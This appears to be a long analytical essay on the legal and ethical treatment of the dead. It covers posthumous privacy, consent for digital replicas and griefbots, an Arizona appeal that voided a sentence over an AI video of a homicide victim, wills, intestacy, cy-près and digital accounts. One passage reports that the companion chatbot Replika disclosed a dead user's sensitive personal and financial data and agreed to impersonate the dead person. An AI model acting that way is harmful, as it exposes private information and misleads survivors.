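Most privacy law stops at death. Recital 27 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, excludes the dead but lets member states make their own rules. Denmark's Data Protection Act, for example, covers people's data for ten years after they die. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) points out that the GDPR and the privacy laws of California and Brazil give people a right to have companies delete their data, but only the living can exercise it. The paper also notes that the EU's AI Act defines deepfakes as imitations of "existing persons", which seems to leave out the dead.

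Conversations with chatbots are particularly revealing data. Van Kempen and colleagues studied several AI companies' 2025 policies and found that the companies dealt with dead users mainly through account rules. OpenAI let users delete their chats and normally removed them within 30 days. It could use conversations to improve its models unless users opted out. Anthropic kept deleted conversations for up to 30 days, or longer if the law required it. Character.AI also accepted deletion requests, but it could keep some data for legal or safety reasons and gave no clear time limit.

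Only a living user can make these choices. If a user dies without opting out, the default stays in place permanently, even if she never knew about it and would have changed it immediately. Relatives who know her password may be able to delete her conversations, but they may also be the people she least wanted to read them.

Van Kempen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, to handle the data of users who had died. ChatGPT referred formal requests to the company, refused to reveal personal information and declined to impersonate the dead, but it indicated that someone with access to the account could delete the chat history without proving that the user had died. Replika revealed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the dead person. This was a small preliminary test, and a chatbot may describe its company's policy incorrectly.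 But Replika's agreement to speak as a dead user was a failure regardless of the written policy.

### Who can permit a replica

Several American states regulate replicas through the right of publicity, which gives people control over commercial uses of their name, voice and image. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024), anyone who puts a realistic digital replica of certain dead people into a film, video or sound recording needs prior consent from whoever holds the right. Without it, they owe at least $10,000. The law exempts news, scholarship, satire, parody and most documentary or biographical portrayals, so it protects much of the free expression OpenAI said it was worried about.

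New York created a similar right in 2021. In December 2025 it strengthened its rule on replicas to require the makers of films, recordings and live musical performances to get the heirs' consent beforehand, according to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended an existing right over everyone's name and image to cover the voice as well. China's Civil Code instead lets close relatives sue over harm to a dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy.

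| Place | Whom the right covers | Who holds it after death | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | People whose likeness had commercial value when they died or because of their death | Whoever received it by will or contract, otherwise the spouse and descendants, then the parents | 70 years |
| New York | People like those in California who lived in the state and died on or after 29 May 2021 | Heirs or others who received the right | 40 years |
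| Tennessee | Everyone | Heirs or others who received the right | 10 years, and longer if commercial use continues |
| China | Everyone | Spouse, children and parents, otherwise other close relatives | While a close relative is alive |

Ochoa describes the time limits on New York's law in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*. In 2025 the Danish government proposed a broader right against realistic digital imitations, which would cover everyone and last for fifty years after death.

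The requirement of commercial value leaves out most people. Drew Crecente would have had to show that his daughter's name or face had commercial value at the time of her death or because of it. A text chatbot might also fall outside California's rule on replicas, which covers a person's voice and visual likeness in recordings and audiovisual works, but not their writing style.

The law also gives the power to consent to people who may not know what the dead person wanted. Suppose a Californian singer dies and leaves a husband and two children but no will. Her husband holds half of the right and each child a quarter. Permission requires more than half, so the husband needs at least one child to agree, but none of them has to consider her wishes. If she instead left a will that gives "everything else" to a charity, the charity controls her voice, even if she never thought about replicas. Heirs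 can also sell the right, so a company that never dealt with her may give permission on her behalf.

A dispute over a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain shows how easily the dead person's own view can be overlooked. The film used a synthetic version of his voice to read words he had never recorded. Harbinja and colleagues report that the director and Bourdain's wife, his literary executor, disagreed about whether the director had permission. Even if she had given it, that would not have shown that Bourdain would have agreed.

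Relatives also have their own reasons for wanting or opposing a replica. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, created an AI version of him partly to campaign for gun control, and in 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in public. Oliver might well have supported the campaign, and his parents probably know better than anyone else whether he would have, but they also had a cause to promote. When fans of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an avatar of him after his death, his parents objected that it reopened their wounds and that nobody had asked them. Their objection is a good reason to take the avatar down, whether or not he would have liked it.

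### Proposals for consent

Harbinja and colleagues propose an enforceable "do not bot me" clause that people could put in a paper or digital will. They would make the decision themselves, so nobody would have to predict what they wanted. But the clause is a form of opt-out, so anyone who writes nothing could still be replicated. It also takes more effort than opting out of organ donation, because a person has to make a will and think of griefbots while doing it, rather than fill in an online form. Going by the survey's figures, most people who don't get around to it would object to a replica.

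The Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska want consent from both the dead person and the person who uses the griefbot. The user's consent matters because a father may pay for a bot of himself that sends his daughter messages she never wanted. Van Kempen and colleagues quote a warning that survivors may feel "stalked by the dead". According to Spitale and Germani, the Cambridge researchers would ideally require the dead person's explicit consent but would accept the next of kin's permission as a minimum. That may be a reasonable compromise, though it brings back all the difficulties with heirs.

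Victoria Haneman, an American law professor, proposes a right to have a dead person's data deleted. The estate could use it to remove the material for a replica before anyone builds one, so nobody would have to find and assess each new bot. But the estate can't easily delete what other people hold. Barbeau had his fiancée's messages because she had sent them to him, and the maker of the Crecente bot needed only a name and a yearbook photo. Deletion is also permanent. A son who is afraid of griefbots might destroy his mother's letters and recordings even though she had hoped her grandchildren would have them.

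Spitale and Germani set the strictest conditions. The person must have decided in life to have a digital ghost, and everyone involved must agree, including the people who use it. The ghost should use only data the person provided for this purpose, make clear that it is artificial, and be used for remembrance or grief support, not for advertising or politics. Access should normally be private. The heirs or the estate should control the ghost and be able to change it, pause it or shut it down. It should preserve what the person left without inventing memories or developing further.

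These conditions would allow a StoryFile interview but rule out Kuyda's bot and Barbeau's. They would probably also rule out most chatbots that compose new answers, even for someone who wanted one. A dying woman who understands that a bot will make things up, and still wants her husband to have it, has made a decision about her own likeness, and it isn't obvious why designers should overrule her. Letting heirs change the bot is also odd in a proposal that starts from the dead person's autonomy, because they could remove opinions of hers that they disliked.

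Most people in the survey would refuse a replica, so silence should normally count as refusal. The best case for an exception is a private bot like Barbeau's, which a close survivor makes from messages the dead person sent them and can delete. Even then, the survivor should look for any sign that the person would have objected, and the company should not reuse the messages. This exception does not cover public bots. If nobody can show that the dead person agreed to a public bot, the company should take it down when a parent reports it through the ordinary form, even if no relative with a large following has complained publicly.

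## The Arizona sentencing with an AI video of the victim

A replica of a dead person can also affect someone who never chose to use it. On 1 May 2025, Judge Todd Lang was about to sentence Gabriel Horcasitas for killing Christopher Pelkey. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother forgave Horcasitas in words she had written. Lang praised the video and sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years in prison. In September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence because the video was unreliable and had made the hearing unfair.

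### From the shooting to the sentence

On the afternoon of 13 November 2021, Pelkey and Horcasitas were both stopped at a red light in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Pelkey got out of his truck and walked toward Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him, according to The Copper Courier. Pelkey was 37 and unarmed. A jury convicted Horcasitas in 2023, but a court vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In March 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

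American courts let victims describe the effects of a crime in a victim impact statement before the judge passes sentence. When the victim is dead, relatives make the statement. Wales had struggled to write hers, and she and her husband decided to use AI to give her brother a voice, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, hesitated at first because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court.

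The video came last, after relatives and friends had spoken. It began with a disclosure, in a copy of Pelkey's voice, that this was a version of him recreated through AI from his picture and voice profile. It also included real footage of him. Wales's script had the AI Pelkey thank the people who had spoken, express his belief in forgiveness and in a God who forgives, and tell Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends. It also had him call the video a true representation of who he was, unlike the portrayal in the courtroom. The script included no request for a particular sentence.

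Lang said, "I loved that AI." He told the family that he felt it was genuine, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas fitted what he had heard about Pelkey's character that day. He noted that the family had angrily demanded the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", and said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

Lang still imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. The term was the standard one, and also the longest available, because the state had not alleged any aggravating factors. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, after one of his shots hit another vehicle. Prosecutors wanted the two terms to run one after the other, but Lang let them run at the same time. The total time was therefore shorter than the state had requested, although the manslaughter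 term was longer, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*.

### Why the appeal was harder to win

Horcasitas filed a notice of appeal the same day, according to the docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026). His lawyer at sentencing, Jason Lamm, accepted that victims have an "unfettered right" to give their views. He told Michigan Public that the issue was how far the judge had relied on the video.

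But Lamm had not objected when Wales played it, so the appeals court reviewed the case only for fundamental error. Courts expect a lawyer to object at once, while the judge may still be able to correct the problem. Lang, for example, could have refused to watch the video or announced that he would give it no weight. The rule also stops a lawyer from keeping quiet until the sentence is announced and complaining only if it is long.

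The Arizona Supreme Court set out the test for fundamental error in *State v. Escalante* (2018). A defendant must first show that an error occurred, and then that it went to the foundation of the case, took away a right essential to his defence, or was so egregious that he could not possibly have had a fair trial. He must also show that the error prejudiced him, unless it is of the third kind, which is prejudicial in itself. If Lamm had objected, the state would instead have had to show that the error was harmless.

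The defence lawyer may have had good reasons to stay silent. Arizona doesn't require victims to disclose their statements in advance, and even the prosecutors said they hadn't known what the family planned to present, according to an Associated Press story in The Akron Legal News. The video also expressed forgiveness for his client, and few defence lawyers would want to interrupt that.

### What the appeals court decided

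On 30 September 2026 three judges upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. No Arizona court had previously ruled on an AI-generated depiction of a victim as impact evidence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes much of the judges' reasoning.

The panel compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 decision about the murder of a police officer. The photographs showed the officer's children at his grave, and the Arizona Supreme Court had thought they came close to being too prejudicial. The panel held that the AI video "crossed that line" because, unlike the photographs, it depicted Pelkey and his thoughts as his sister imagined them rather than an actual event. The panel considered the real footage of Pelkey in the video permissible.

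Strong emotion was therefore only part of the problem. The photographs of the children were probably at least as upsetting as a message of forgiveness. The panel's more distinctive objection was that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice and opinions. A judge who hears a sister's belief knows it is an interpretation, but the video presented that belief as Pelkey's own statement.

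The judges also held that no disclaimer could cure this error, and pointed to the line in which the likeness called itself a true representation of Pelkey. The opening disclosure explained how Wales had made the pictures and the voice, but it gave Lang no reason to doubt that the opinions were Pelkey's, and the script then presented them as his.

Finally, the panel had to decide whether the video had affected the sentence. It acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how Lang had used the video, but found "no question it played a role". The panel concluded that his reliance on it had prejudiced Horcasitas so much that the sentencing was fundamentally unfair. The U.S. Supreme Court used nearly the same standard in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), which allowed victim impact statements in death penalty cases but left defendants a remedy when such evidence makes a proceeding fundamentally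 unfair.

This last step is the least certain. The video's message was more merciful than that of the relatives, who wanted the maximum sentence, which Lang imposed. If he had followed the video's apparent message, Horcasitas would probably have received less time. The video may still have hurt Horcasitas by making Pelkey more vivid and likeable, so that his death seemed a greater loss. Or Lang may have decided on 10.5 years before he saw it. Nobody can tell from Lang's remarks, and the panel resolved the doubt in favour of Horcasitas.

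### The case for the video

The state argued that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales, who was close to her brother, believed he would have said. It was also consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read aloud at the hearing. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family added that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing.

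Lang seems to have known whose work the video was, since he said the family had let Chris speak from his heart "as you saw it". Horcasitas's appellate lawyer, Kristen Reller, objected that the video did not disclose who had written the words. Lang's next remark, that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum, was better evidence for her. It was Wales who had left that request out of the script, but Lang treated the omission as though it told him something about her brother. A judge can evidently know that a relative wrote the words and still respond to them as the dead man's.

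Wales said she had tried not to make her brother say what she was feeling, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI delivers victim-impact statement in US* (2025). Her claim is more credible because the likeness offered forgiveness while the relatives demanded the maximum sentence. But even honest relatives often misjudge what patients would choose, so her honesty can't show that she was right about what her brother would have said.

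The law professor Paul Cassell defended such videos soon after the sentencing, in an article reposted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*. One purpose of an impact statement is to give the judge a glimpse of the life the defendant ended. Courts already accept photographs for this purpose, and in 2009 the California Supreme Court approved an eight-minute home movie of a victim's family trip to Disneyland. Cassell thought an AI-generated statement built on the same practice, and he would allow it within reasonable limits set by the trial judge.

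His examples support the part of Wales's video that the appeals court allowed. A home movie shows a judge how a boy laughed at Disneyland, even if his parents misremember the day. In the synthetic part of Wales's video, everything about Pelkey except his face and voice had to come from her.

In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales compared AI with photography, which she said American courts took about fifteen years and five landmark cases to accept. Familiarity may well make judges less easily swayed by a talking likeness. But it would not answer the panel's main objection, because courts came to trust photographs as records of what had been in front of the camera.

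### Reporting what someone would say and speaking as that person

Suppose Wales had instead told Horcasitas, "Chris was a forgiving man, and I think he would have forgiven you." Lang would have known who was making the claim. He could have asked her why she thought so, allowed for her love of her brother, and compared her answer with what Chris's friends had said. Wales could have told him she was certain about the forgiveness but only guessing about the friendship.

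Writing the statement in the first person, as Pelkey, removes these qualifications. When a living man says he believes in forgiveness, he is reporting his own mind, so his statement is usually the best evidence of what he believes. The same sentence from a replica is evidence only of what the person who wrote it thought about him, yet it sounds like his own report and doesn't show how confident the writer was.

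A full script also has to go further than the evidence. Suppose it contains ten claims about a dead man's views, and his sister has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are right is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. In her own account, the sister can stop after the two claims she is sure of, but a likeness that stopped there, or kept adding "probably", would be a much less convincing impression of her brother.

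Pelkey's brother read the judge a statement in Pelkey's own words, while the video used an AI version of Pelkey's voice to deliver words that somebody else wrote. The video seems more authentic, but the reading is much better evidence of what Pelkey thought.

Forgiveness raises a further problem because it is something a person does as well as feels. On a common view, only the victim of a wrong can forgive it. Wales can forgive Horcasitas for taking her brother from her, and she can predict that Pelkey would have forgiven him for the shooting. Lang spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness", but even if Wales's prediction is correct, Pelkey himself never forgave Horcasitas.

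Cassell writes that relatives stand in for the victim in a homicide case. *The Victims' Rights Mismatch*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, rejects this view. It argues that the main victim is gone and the dead cannot sensibly have a right of expression, so grieving relatives should be understood as exercising their own rights. On that view, excluding the video did not silence Pelkey. Wales kept her right to tell the judge about her loss and what kind of man her brother was. Jules Epstein, a law professor at Temple University, had suggested much the same solution to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025): judges could exclude such videos and let witnesses describe what the victim might have said.

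The availability of a relative's own account also matters to the formula in the first section. There, a third party could benefit from the act. Here a third party, Horcasitas, may pay for it with time in prison. If C is the expected cost to him, whatever Pelkey would have wanted, the threshold for acting becomes:

p > (A + C) / (A + R)

R is the loss if Pelkey would have wanted the video and the judge never sees it. That loss is modest when Wales can tell the judge the same things herself. Once C is as large as R, even certainty about Pelkey's wishes doesn't justify playing the video.

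Even if the script was accurate, Pelkey might not have agreed to the replica. He might have forgiven Horcasitas and still have disliked the idea of his sister speaking for him through a replica, as most people in the survey about Catherine disliked the idea of one. The appeals court decided the case on fairness to Horcasitas, so it did not need to settle whether Wales could presume her brother's consent or who controlled his likeness after his death.

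### The new sentencing hearing

By 6 October 2026 no court had set a firm date for the new hearing. Wales expects Lang to preside again. She plans to travel from New York and read her brother's script aloud. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." A lawyer has warned the family that using AI again could lead to another appeal.

The defence would find it hard to object to Wales reading the words aloud, since Reller told the appeals court that the same words from a relative would not have had the video's air of authenticity. If Wales reads "I believe in forgiveness", she will still be speaking as her brother, but everyone in the room will see that she is the speaker. She could avoid the remaining ambiguity by changing "I believe" to "Chris believed".

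Lang can't forget the video, however. Wales thinks critics have judged Lang unfairly on a soundbite, because he spoke for about half an hour and, by her account, mentioned the video only once. But as Bot Mutiny points out, he refers to it several times in the excerpt in the appeals court's opinion. If he imposes 10.5 years again, he will need to explain the sentence using the evidence he was allowed to consider.

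## Wills, charitable gifts and online accounts after death

Christopher Pelkey's sister could tell the court only what she believed his views were. A will contains the dead person's own instructions, but English courts must still ignore some of them. Under the Wills Act 1837, a will must be in writing and signed, and two witnesses must be present together when the person signs it or confirms the signature. If a woman shows her signature to one neighbour in the morning and another in the afternoon, the will is invalid. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) points out that this rule applies even when the person's wishes are very clear. The woman's property then passes under an earlier valid will or, if there is none, under the intestacy rules.

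### Why courts want signatures and witnesses

*Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century* (2019) reviews the four reasons lawyers usually give for these formalities. A signed document is lasting evidence of what its author wanted. Witnesses make forgery and bullying harder. The small ceremony warns people that they are doing something serious, and the standard form helps a court to recognise a will.

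Glover (2016), in *Minimizing Probate-Error Risk*, compares the formalities for making a will to a pregnancy test, which detects a hormone rather than an embryo. A court can't observe intentions, so it checks for signatures instead. Accepting a document that the dead person didn't intend as a will is a false positive, and rejecting one that they did is a false negative. Glover argues that strict rules cause far too many false negatives, and that reform should reduce the total number of errors.

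Suppose 80 of every 100 defective wills are genuine. Rejecting them all would produce 80 mistakes, whereas judges who examined each one and were right 90 per cent of the time would make only ten. The figures are invented, but a missing witness is weak evidence of fraud, because a forger has every reason to get the formalities right. This comparison leaves out the cost of the hearings and a benefit of strict rules, which let people complain about their children or consider who deserves the house in a letter without worrying that a judge will treat it as a will.

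### When courts excuse a defect

In Queensland, a court can accept a document that breaks the formal rules for wills if the dead person intended it to be their will. The best-known example is an unsent text message that a man wrote to his brother shortly before dying in 2016. According to the University of Tasmania, it left his house and pension to the brother and a nephew, gave instructions for his ashes, and ended with the date and the words "My will". His widow, supported by his son, asked the court to apply the intestacy rules instead, but the judge accepted the text as a will (HSF Kramer, *Australian court holds that unsent text message can act as valid will*, 2017).

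Erika Kaegi-Fluri's note to her daughter Juliana looked more like a will in some ways, because it was on paper and signed. Her 2020 will, made after a long dispute with Juliana over money, had left everything to two friends and an animal charity. In the note, written in June 2022, she said that she was changing her will, that the friends and the charity had let her down, and that she left Juliana the house and all her money. She added that she would make a new will with a lawyer when she got better. She died in hospital about six weeks later, without sending the note or seeing a lawyer.

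In *Wool v Marino* (2024), the Supreme Court of Queensland refused to treat the note as a will. Juliana had to show that her mother, Erika, meant the note to take effect "without more", but it could equally have been an expression of love and regret that described a plan. Erika had talked since March about changing her will, but in May she told medical staff that she wouldn't leave money to "any human". She was also in cognitive decline, and her feelings about people changed with her mood.

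Glover treats formalities as evidence of intention, but this case depended on more than what Erika wanted. Even if on 6 June she sincerely wanted Juliana to inherit, she may not yet have decided that Juliana would. In David Enoch's terms, a person exercises sovereignty by making a will, not by wishing to make one.

The Law Commission has proposed a similar power for English courts. They could accept any record, including a video or sound recording, if it showed the person's clear and genuine intentions and those intentions had not changed by the time of death. Unrecorded remarks would not count. The Commission accepts that this would create some uncertainty, but has found that similar powers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand haven't led to a disproportionate rise in litigation. According to Rose (2026), in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, the government had not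 formally responded by 25 November 2026, though a justice minister said work was progressing.

### What intestacy rules presume

When someone dies without a will, the law has to choose who gets their property, whereas surgeons who are unsure of a dead person's unstated wishes can leave the organs alone. Intestacy rules are usually defended as a guess at what most people in the dead person's position would have chosen, and the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, gives this as one of its aims.

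Listokin and Morley (2023) tested the guess in *A Survey of Preferences for Estate Distribution at Death* by asking a representative sample of 9,000 American adults to divide their property as if they were about to die. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the wills of the dead, which reveal little about people who never made one. In one Florida study, only 17 per cent of the people who had died had a will in the court records.

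| Who survives | Share under intestacy rules | Average share people wanted to give |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse, in a traditional family with children | 100% under the model code | about 52% |
| Live-in unmarried partner, no children | Nothing in any state | 43% |
| Live-in unmarried partner, no children or living parents | Nothing in any state | 58% |

A few states do provide for partners who have registered their relationship. *A Survey of Preferences for Estate Distribution at Death Part 2*, by Listokin and Morley, found that people would also give much less to their parents than the law does, and much more to siblings, extended family and friends.

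The average share people want to leave their spouse can be 52 per cent even if most don't want to leave about half. Suppose five married people want to leave their spouses 0, 40, 50, 70 and 100 per cent, which averages 52. A rule that gives the spouse everything differs from their wishes by an average of 48 percentage points, compared with 26 for a rule that gives half, but each rule gives only one of the five exactly what they wanted. Listokin and Morley found that for most types of family, no single division had majority support.

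They suggest that intestacy law also serves other purposes, such as simplicity and the welfare of the family, which may justify giving a spouse more than the average person would. A man who tells a survey that he wants his children to have half may not have considered that his widow would need to sell the house to pay them. It is harder to justify leaving nothing to a partner of twenty years, when people with such partners would on average leave them about half.

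The rules for dividing an estate when there is no will could match people's wishes more closely if they used more information about the person who died. Women, African Americans, and people with less money or education wanted to leave less to their spouses. But most people would find it intolerable for a widow's share to depend on her husband's race, however accurate the rule was. Anyone who doesn't like the default division can make a will, although this helps only people who know what the default is.

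### Redirecting a charitable gift

A charitable gift can outlast its purpose. A court may then use cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", to redirect the money to a similar purpose. The judge has to extend the donor's actual decision to circumstances the donor didn't foresee.

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to pay for books, newspapers, speeches and other means of creating "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left another $2,000 to help people who escaped from the slave states. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery while his relatives were contesting the will, and they argued that the gifts had failed and the money should go to them.

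In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court in Massachusetts held that Jackson had wanted to help enslaved people, not just to bring about one change in the law. It sent the $10,000 to a commission that supported and educated freed people in the South, and the $2,000 to poor black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

Two of Jackson's trustees, who had both campaigned alongside him for years, disagreed about the larger gift. William Lloyd Garrison favoured the commission, while Wendell Phillips wanted to fund an anti-slavery newspaper that was now campaigning for black men to have the vote. Phillips's plan was closer to Jackson's method of changing public opinion, but Garrison's did more for the people Jackson wanted to help. Jackson's words didn't show which mattered more to him, because in 1861 he didn't have to choose.

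The traditional American test for changing the purpose of a charitable gift is based on what the donor intended, and allows a change only when the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. Many states now also allow a change when the purpose has become wasteful. In England, the Charities Act 2011 requires whoever redirects a gift to consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to its purposes, and what would be suitable and effective in current social and economic conditions.

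The difference matters most when the donor's purpose is still possible but looks like a poor use of the money. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left a fortune in oil shares to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. The shares were worth roughly $10 million, but within a decade the fund had grown to more than $300 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, arguing that Buck would have wanted this if she had known how much there would be. In 1986 a judge refused because the money could still be spent in Marin. A court that weighed present needs would have had more reason to allow this.

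The foundation's argument resembles the claim in Ronald Dworkin's painting example that the owner would have acted differently if he had known what the painting was worth. The foundation may have been right about Buck, but she had named a county, and it could only guess what she would have named instead.

Following the donor's intention can also destroy a gift. Augustus Bacon, a US senator, left land to the city of Macon, Georgia, for a park that only white people could use. When the city could no longer lawfully exclude black people, the Georgia courts refused to use cy-près to open the park to everyone. They concluded, probably correctly, that Bacon would have preferred no park to an integrated one, so the land went to his heirs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this in *Evans v. Abney* (1970). Under a test that gave weight to the needs of people living in Macon, the courts could have kept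 the park open, but they could not have claimed to be doing what Bacon wanted.

### How long the dead can decide

A gift in a will can be void even when nobody disputes what the dead person wanted. Suppose a man leaves his farm to "the first of my grandchildren to become a doctor". Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, the gift is void unless it is certain from the start that whether anyone qualifies will be settled within 21 years of the death of some person who was alive when the gift took effect. The man's daughter might have a child after his death, everyone who was alive when he died might then die, and that grandchild might become a doctor thirty years later. Because this is possible, however unlikely, the gift fails immediately.

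English law is now less strict. For wills made since April 2010, the limit is a fixed 125 years, and courts wait to see whether somebody qualifies within that time. Several American states have extended the period to centuries or abolished the rule for many trusts. Charitable trusts can last forever, which is one reason they need cy-près.

Under the traditional rule, the court would refuse to uphold the man's gift even if his wishes were certain (p = 1 in the formula from the first section), because the rule protects the living from having to use land and money as somebody long dead directed. Relatives can also challenge a recent will. Juliana lost her claim that the note was a will, but she could still ask the court for maintenance from her mother's estate, even though her mother had deliberately left her out.

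### Online accounts and private messages

A person's letters usually pass to their heirs along with the drawer they are in. In most American states, emails and other digital property instead come under the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), a model law from 2015. It sets an order of authority for deciding what a company must disclose to an executor, the person who administers the estate:

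1. The company follows any choice the user made with its own online tool for this purpose, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, provided the user could change that choice at any time.
2. If she made no such choice, it follows her will or another record of her instructions.
3. If she left no instructions at all, the terms of service apply.

The online tool takes priority even if the will is more recent. Suppose a woman names her boyfriend in the tool in 2019, then marries someone else and makes a will in 2026 that gives her husband access to all her accounts. If she forgets about the tool, her former boyfriend gets her messages. This order suits companies because they can check their own settings more easily than they can interpret a will, but it can put an old setting ahead of a careful decision made with witnesses. The terms of service come last for a better reason. Hardly anybody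 reads them, and agreeing to them to open an account is weak evidence of what the user wanted after death.

If the user left no instructions, RUFADAA treats her silence as consent to disclose some of her data. Her executor can normally get her stored files and other digital property, along with a catalogue of whom she wrote to and when. Silence doesn't count as consent to disclose what her messages say, so the company doesn't have to release their contents unless she agreed to it or a court orders it.

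This division is reasonable for most people. An executor may need the catalogue to find out that a dead woman had a bank account, while her messages may contain secrets, including other people's, that can't be made private again once someone reads them. But the catalogue can be revealing too. A husband who sees that his wife sent two hundred messages to a divorce lawyer, or to a man he has never heard of, can infer a good deal even if he can't open them.

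Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the opposite view of messages in 2018. A 15-year-old girl had been killed by a train, and her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had killed herself. The court held that they could, because heirs inherit digital correspondence as they do letters and diaries. This comparison makes the law consistent, but teenagers may write things in a private chat that they would never keep on paper at home.

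### Schafer's software representative

Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, proposed in *ZombAIs* (2010) that people could train software to answer questions about their wills after they died. He gives the example of a man who leaves his property to "my grandchildren". After the man dies, his family learns that his son had a secret child outside marriage, and they can't ask him whether he would have wanted to include this grandchild.

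Earlier attempts to build computer judges largely failed because laws are vague, experts disagree about the right answer, and too few published decisions exist to learn from. Schafer saw that a will avoids much of this difficulty because one person writes the rules and also knows how to interpret them. He compared his system to voice recognition software that learns a single speaker's accent.

The user would answer standard questions, such as whether nature matters more than nurture, or whether he would save a relative or a friend from a burning building. A neural network would learn from his answers and try to predict new ones, and he would correct its mistakes. He alone would decide when the system was good enough to represent him. A court could see how accurate it had been from a log of its right and wrong answers.

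The user's approval gives this software an important advantage over most of the preference predictors described earlier. A man who tests the software and decides to rely on it has chosen an interpreter for his will, much as a patient does when she gives her daughter leeway. He has expressly consented to the system, even if its answer about the secret grandchild is only a prediction.

The log could still mislead a court. Suppose the software answers 950 of 1,000 practice questions correctly, including 891 of the 900 easy ones but only 59 of the 100 hard ones. Families rarely go to court over easy questions, so the software's accuracy on disputed questions would be much closer to 59 per cent than to 95. The man might also have changed his views about family if he had discovered a secret grandchild, and no training session could have captured that change.

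Schafer admits that it is highly unrealistic to assume that a person's values stay the same while circumstances change. He also warns that somebody might hack the system and pass off their own wishes as the dead man's. A greedy nephew who helped his uncle train the system could do this without hacking it. Schafer also doubts that society should always carry out the true wishes of the dead, who outnumber the living "by some margin".

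An ordinary agent's authority ends when the principal dies, and Schafer prefers to treat the software as a new way to record wishes rather than as a legal representative. But unlike a recording, the software can produce new statements. Under the draft bill in the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law Volume II* (2025), a court could accept a defective document only if it reflected the dead person's intentions from the time it was made until they died. An answer that software composes after the death can't meet that test. At most, it could be evidence about what an existing will means.

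### Language models as readers of wills

Modern language models can comment on a will without any training by the person who wrote it, but most of the research so far is about contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (2024), in *Generative Interpretation*, used famous contract disputes to argue that models can help courts estimate what words mean in context, measure their ambiguity, fill gaps, and judge how much a piece of outside evidence proves.

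Critics asked how anyone could tell whether the models were right. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman tested this by hiding a term in a real contract, asking readers to predict it, and comparing their answers with what the parties had actually agreed. Members of the public recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and law students and lawyers did only slightly better. The rest of a contract therefore contains information about a missing term, though human readers often fail to recover it.

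Researchers could test models on wills in the same way, but a high score might be less reassuring. Many wills leave everything to a spouse or children, so a model could do well by guessing the usual gift. If somebody hid the names in Erika Kaegi-Fluri's 2020 will and told the model only that she had one child, it might well guess Juliana. People make wills partly to depart from what others would expect of them, and a model that fills gaps with typical wishes, much as intestacy rules do, would be least reliable for those people.

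Models have also given unstable answers about legal language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that their judgments of ordinary meaning changed with the form of the question, and agreed with human judgments only moderately at best. Most of the models in that study had little training beyond predicting text, so newer ones may be more consistent. Even consistent models would still face the objection in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that a model can produce persuasive legal prose without doing the reasoning the prose seems to show.

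A safer use is to help people find relevant laws and clauses. *A Framework to Retrieve Relevant Laws for Will Execution*, by Islam, Kwak and colleagues, combines search with a language model to find the statutes that apply to a statement in a will. A judge can then check whether the statutes are relevant. A model could similarly search a long will for clauses that bear on "my grandchildren". If an earlier clause gives a watch to "each of my three grandchildren", the judge can check the wording and consider whether the man had a fixed group in mind. If the model instead reports that he valued family unity and would have welcomed the fourth grandchild, it may have made up both claims.

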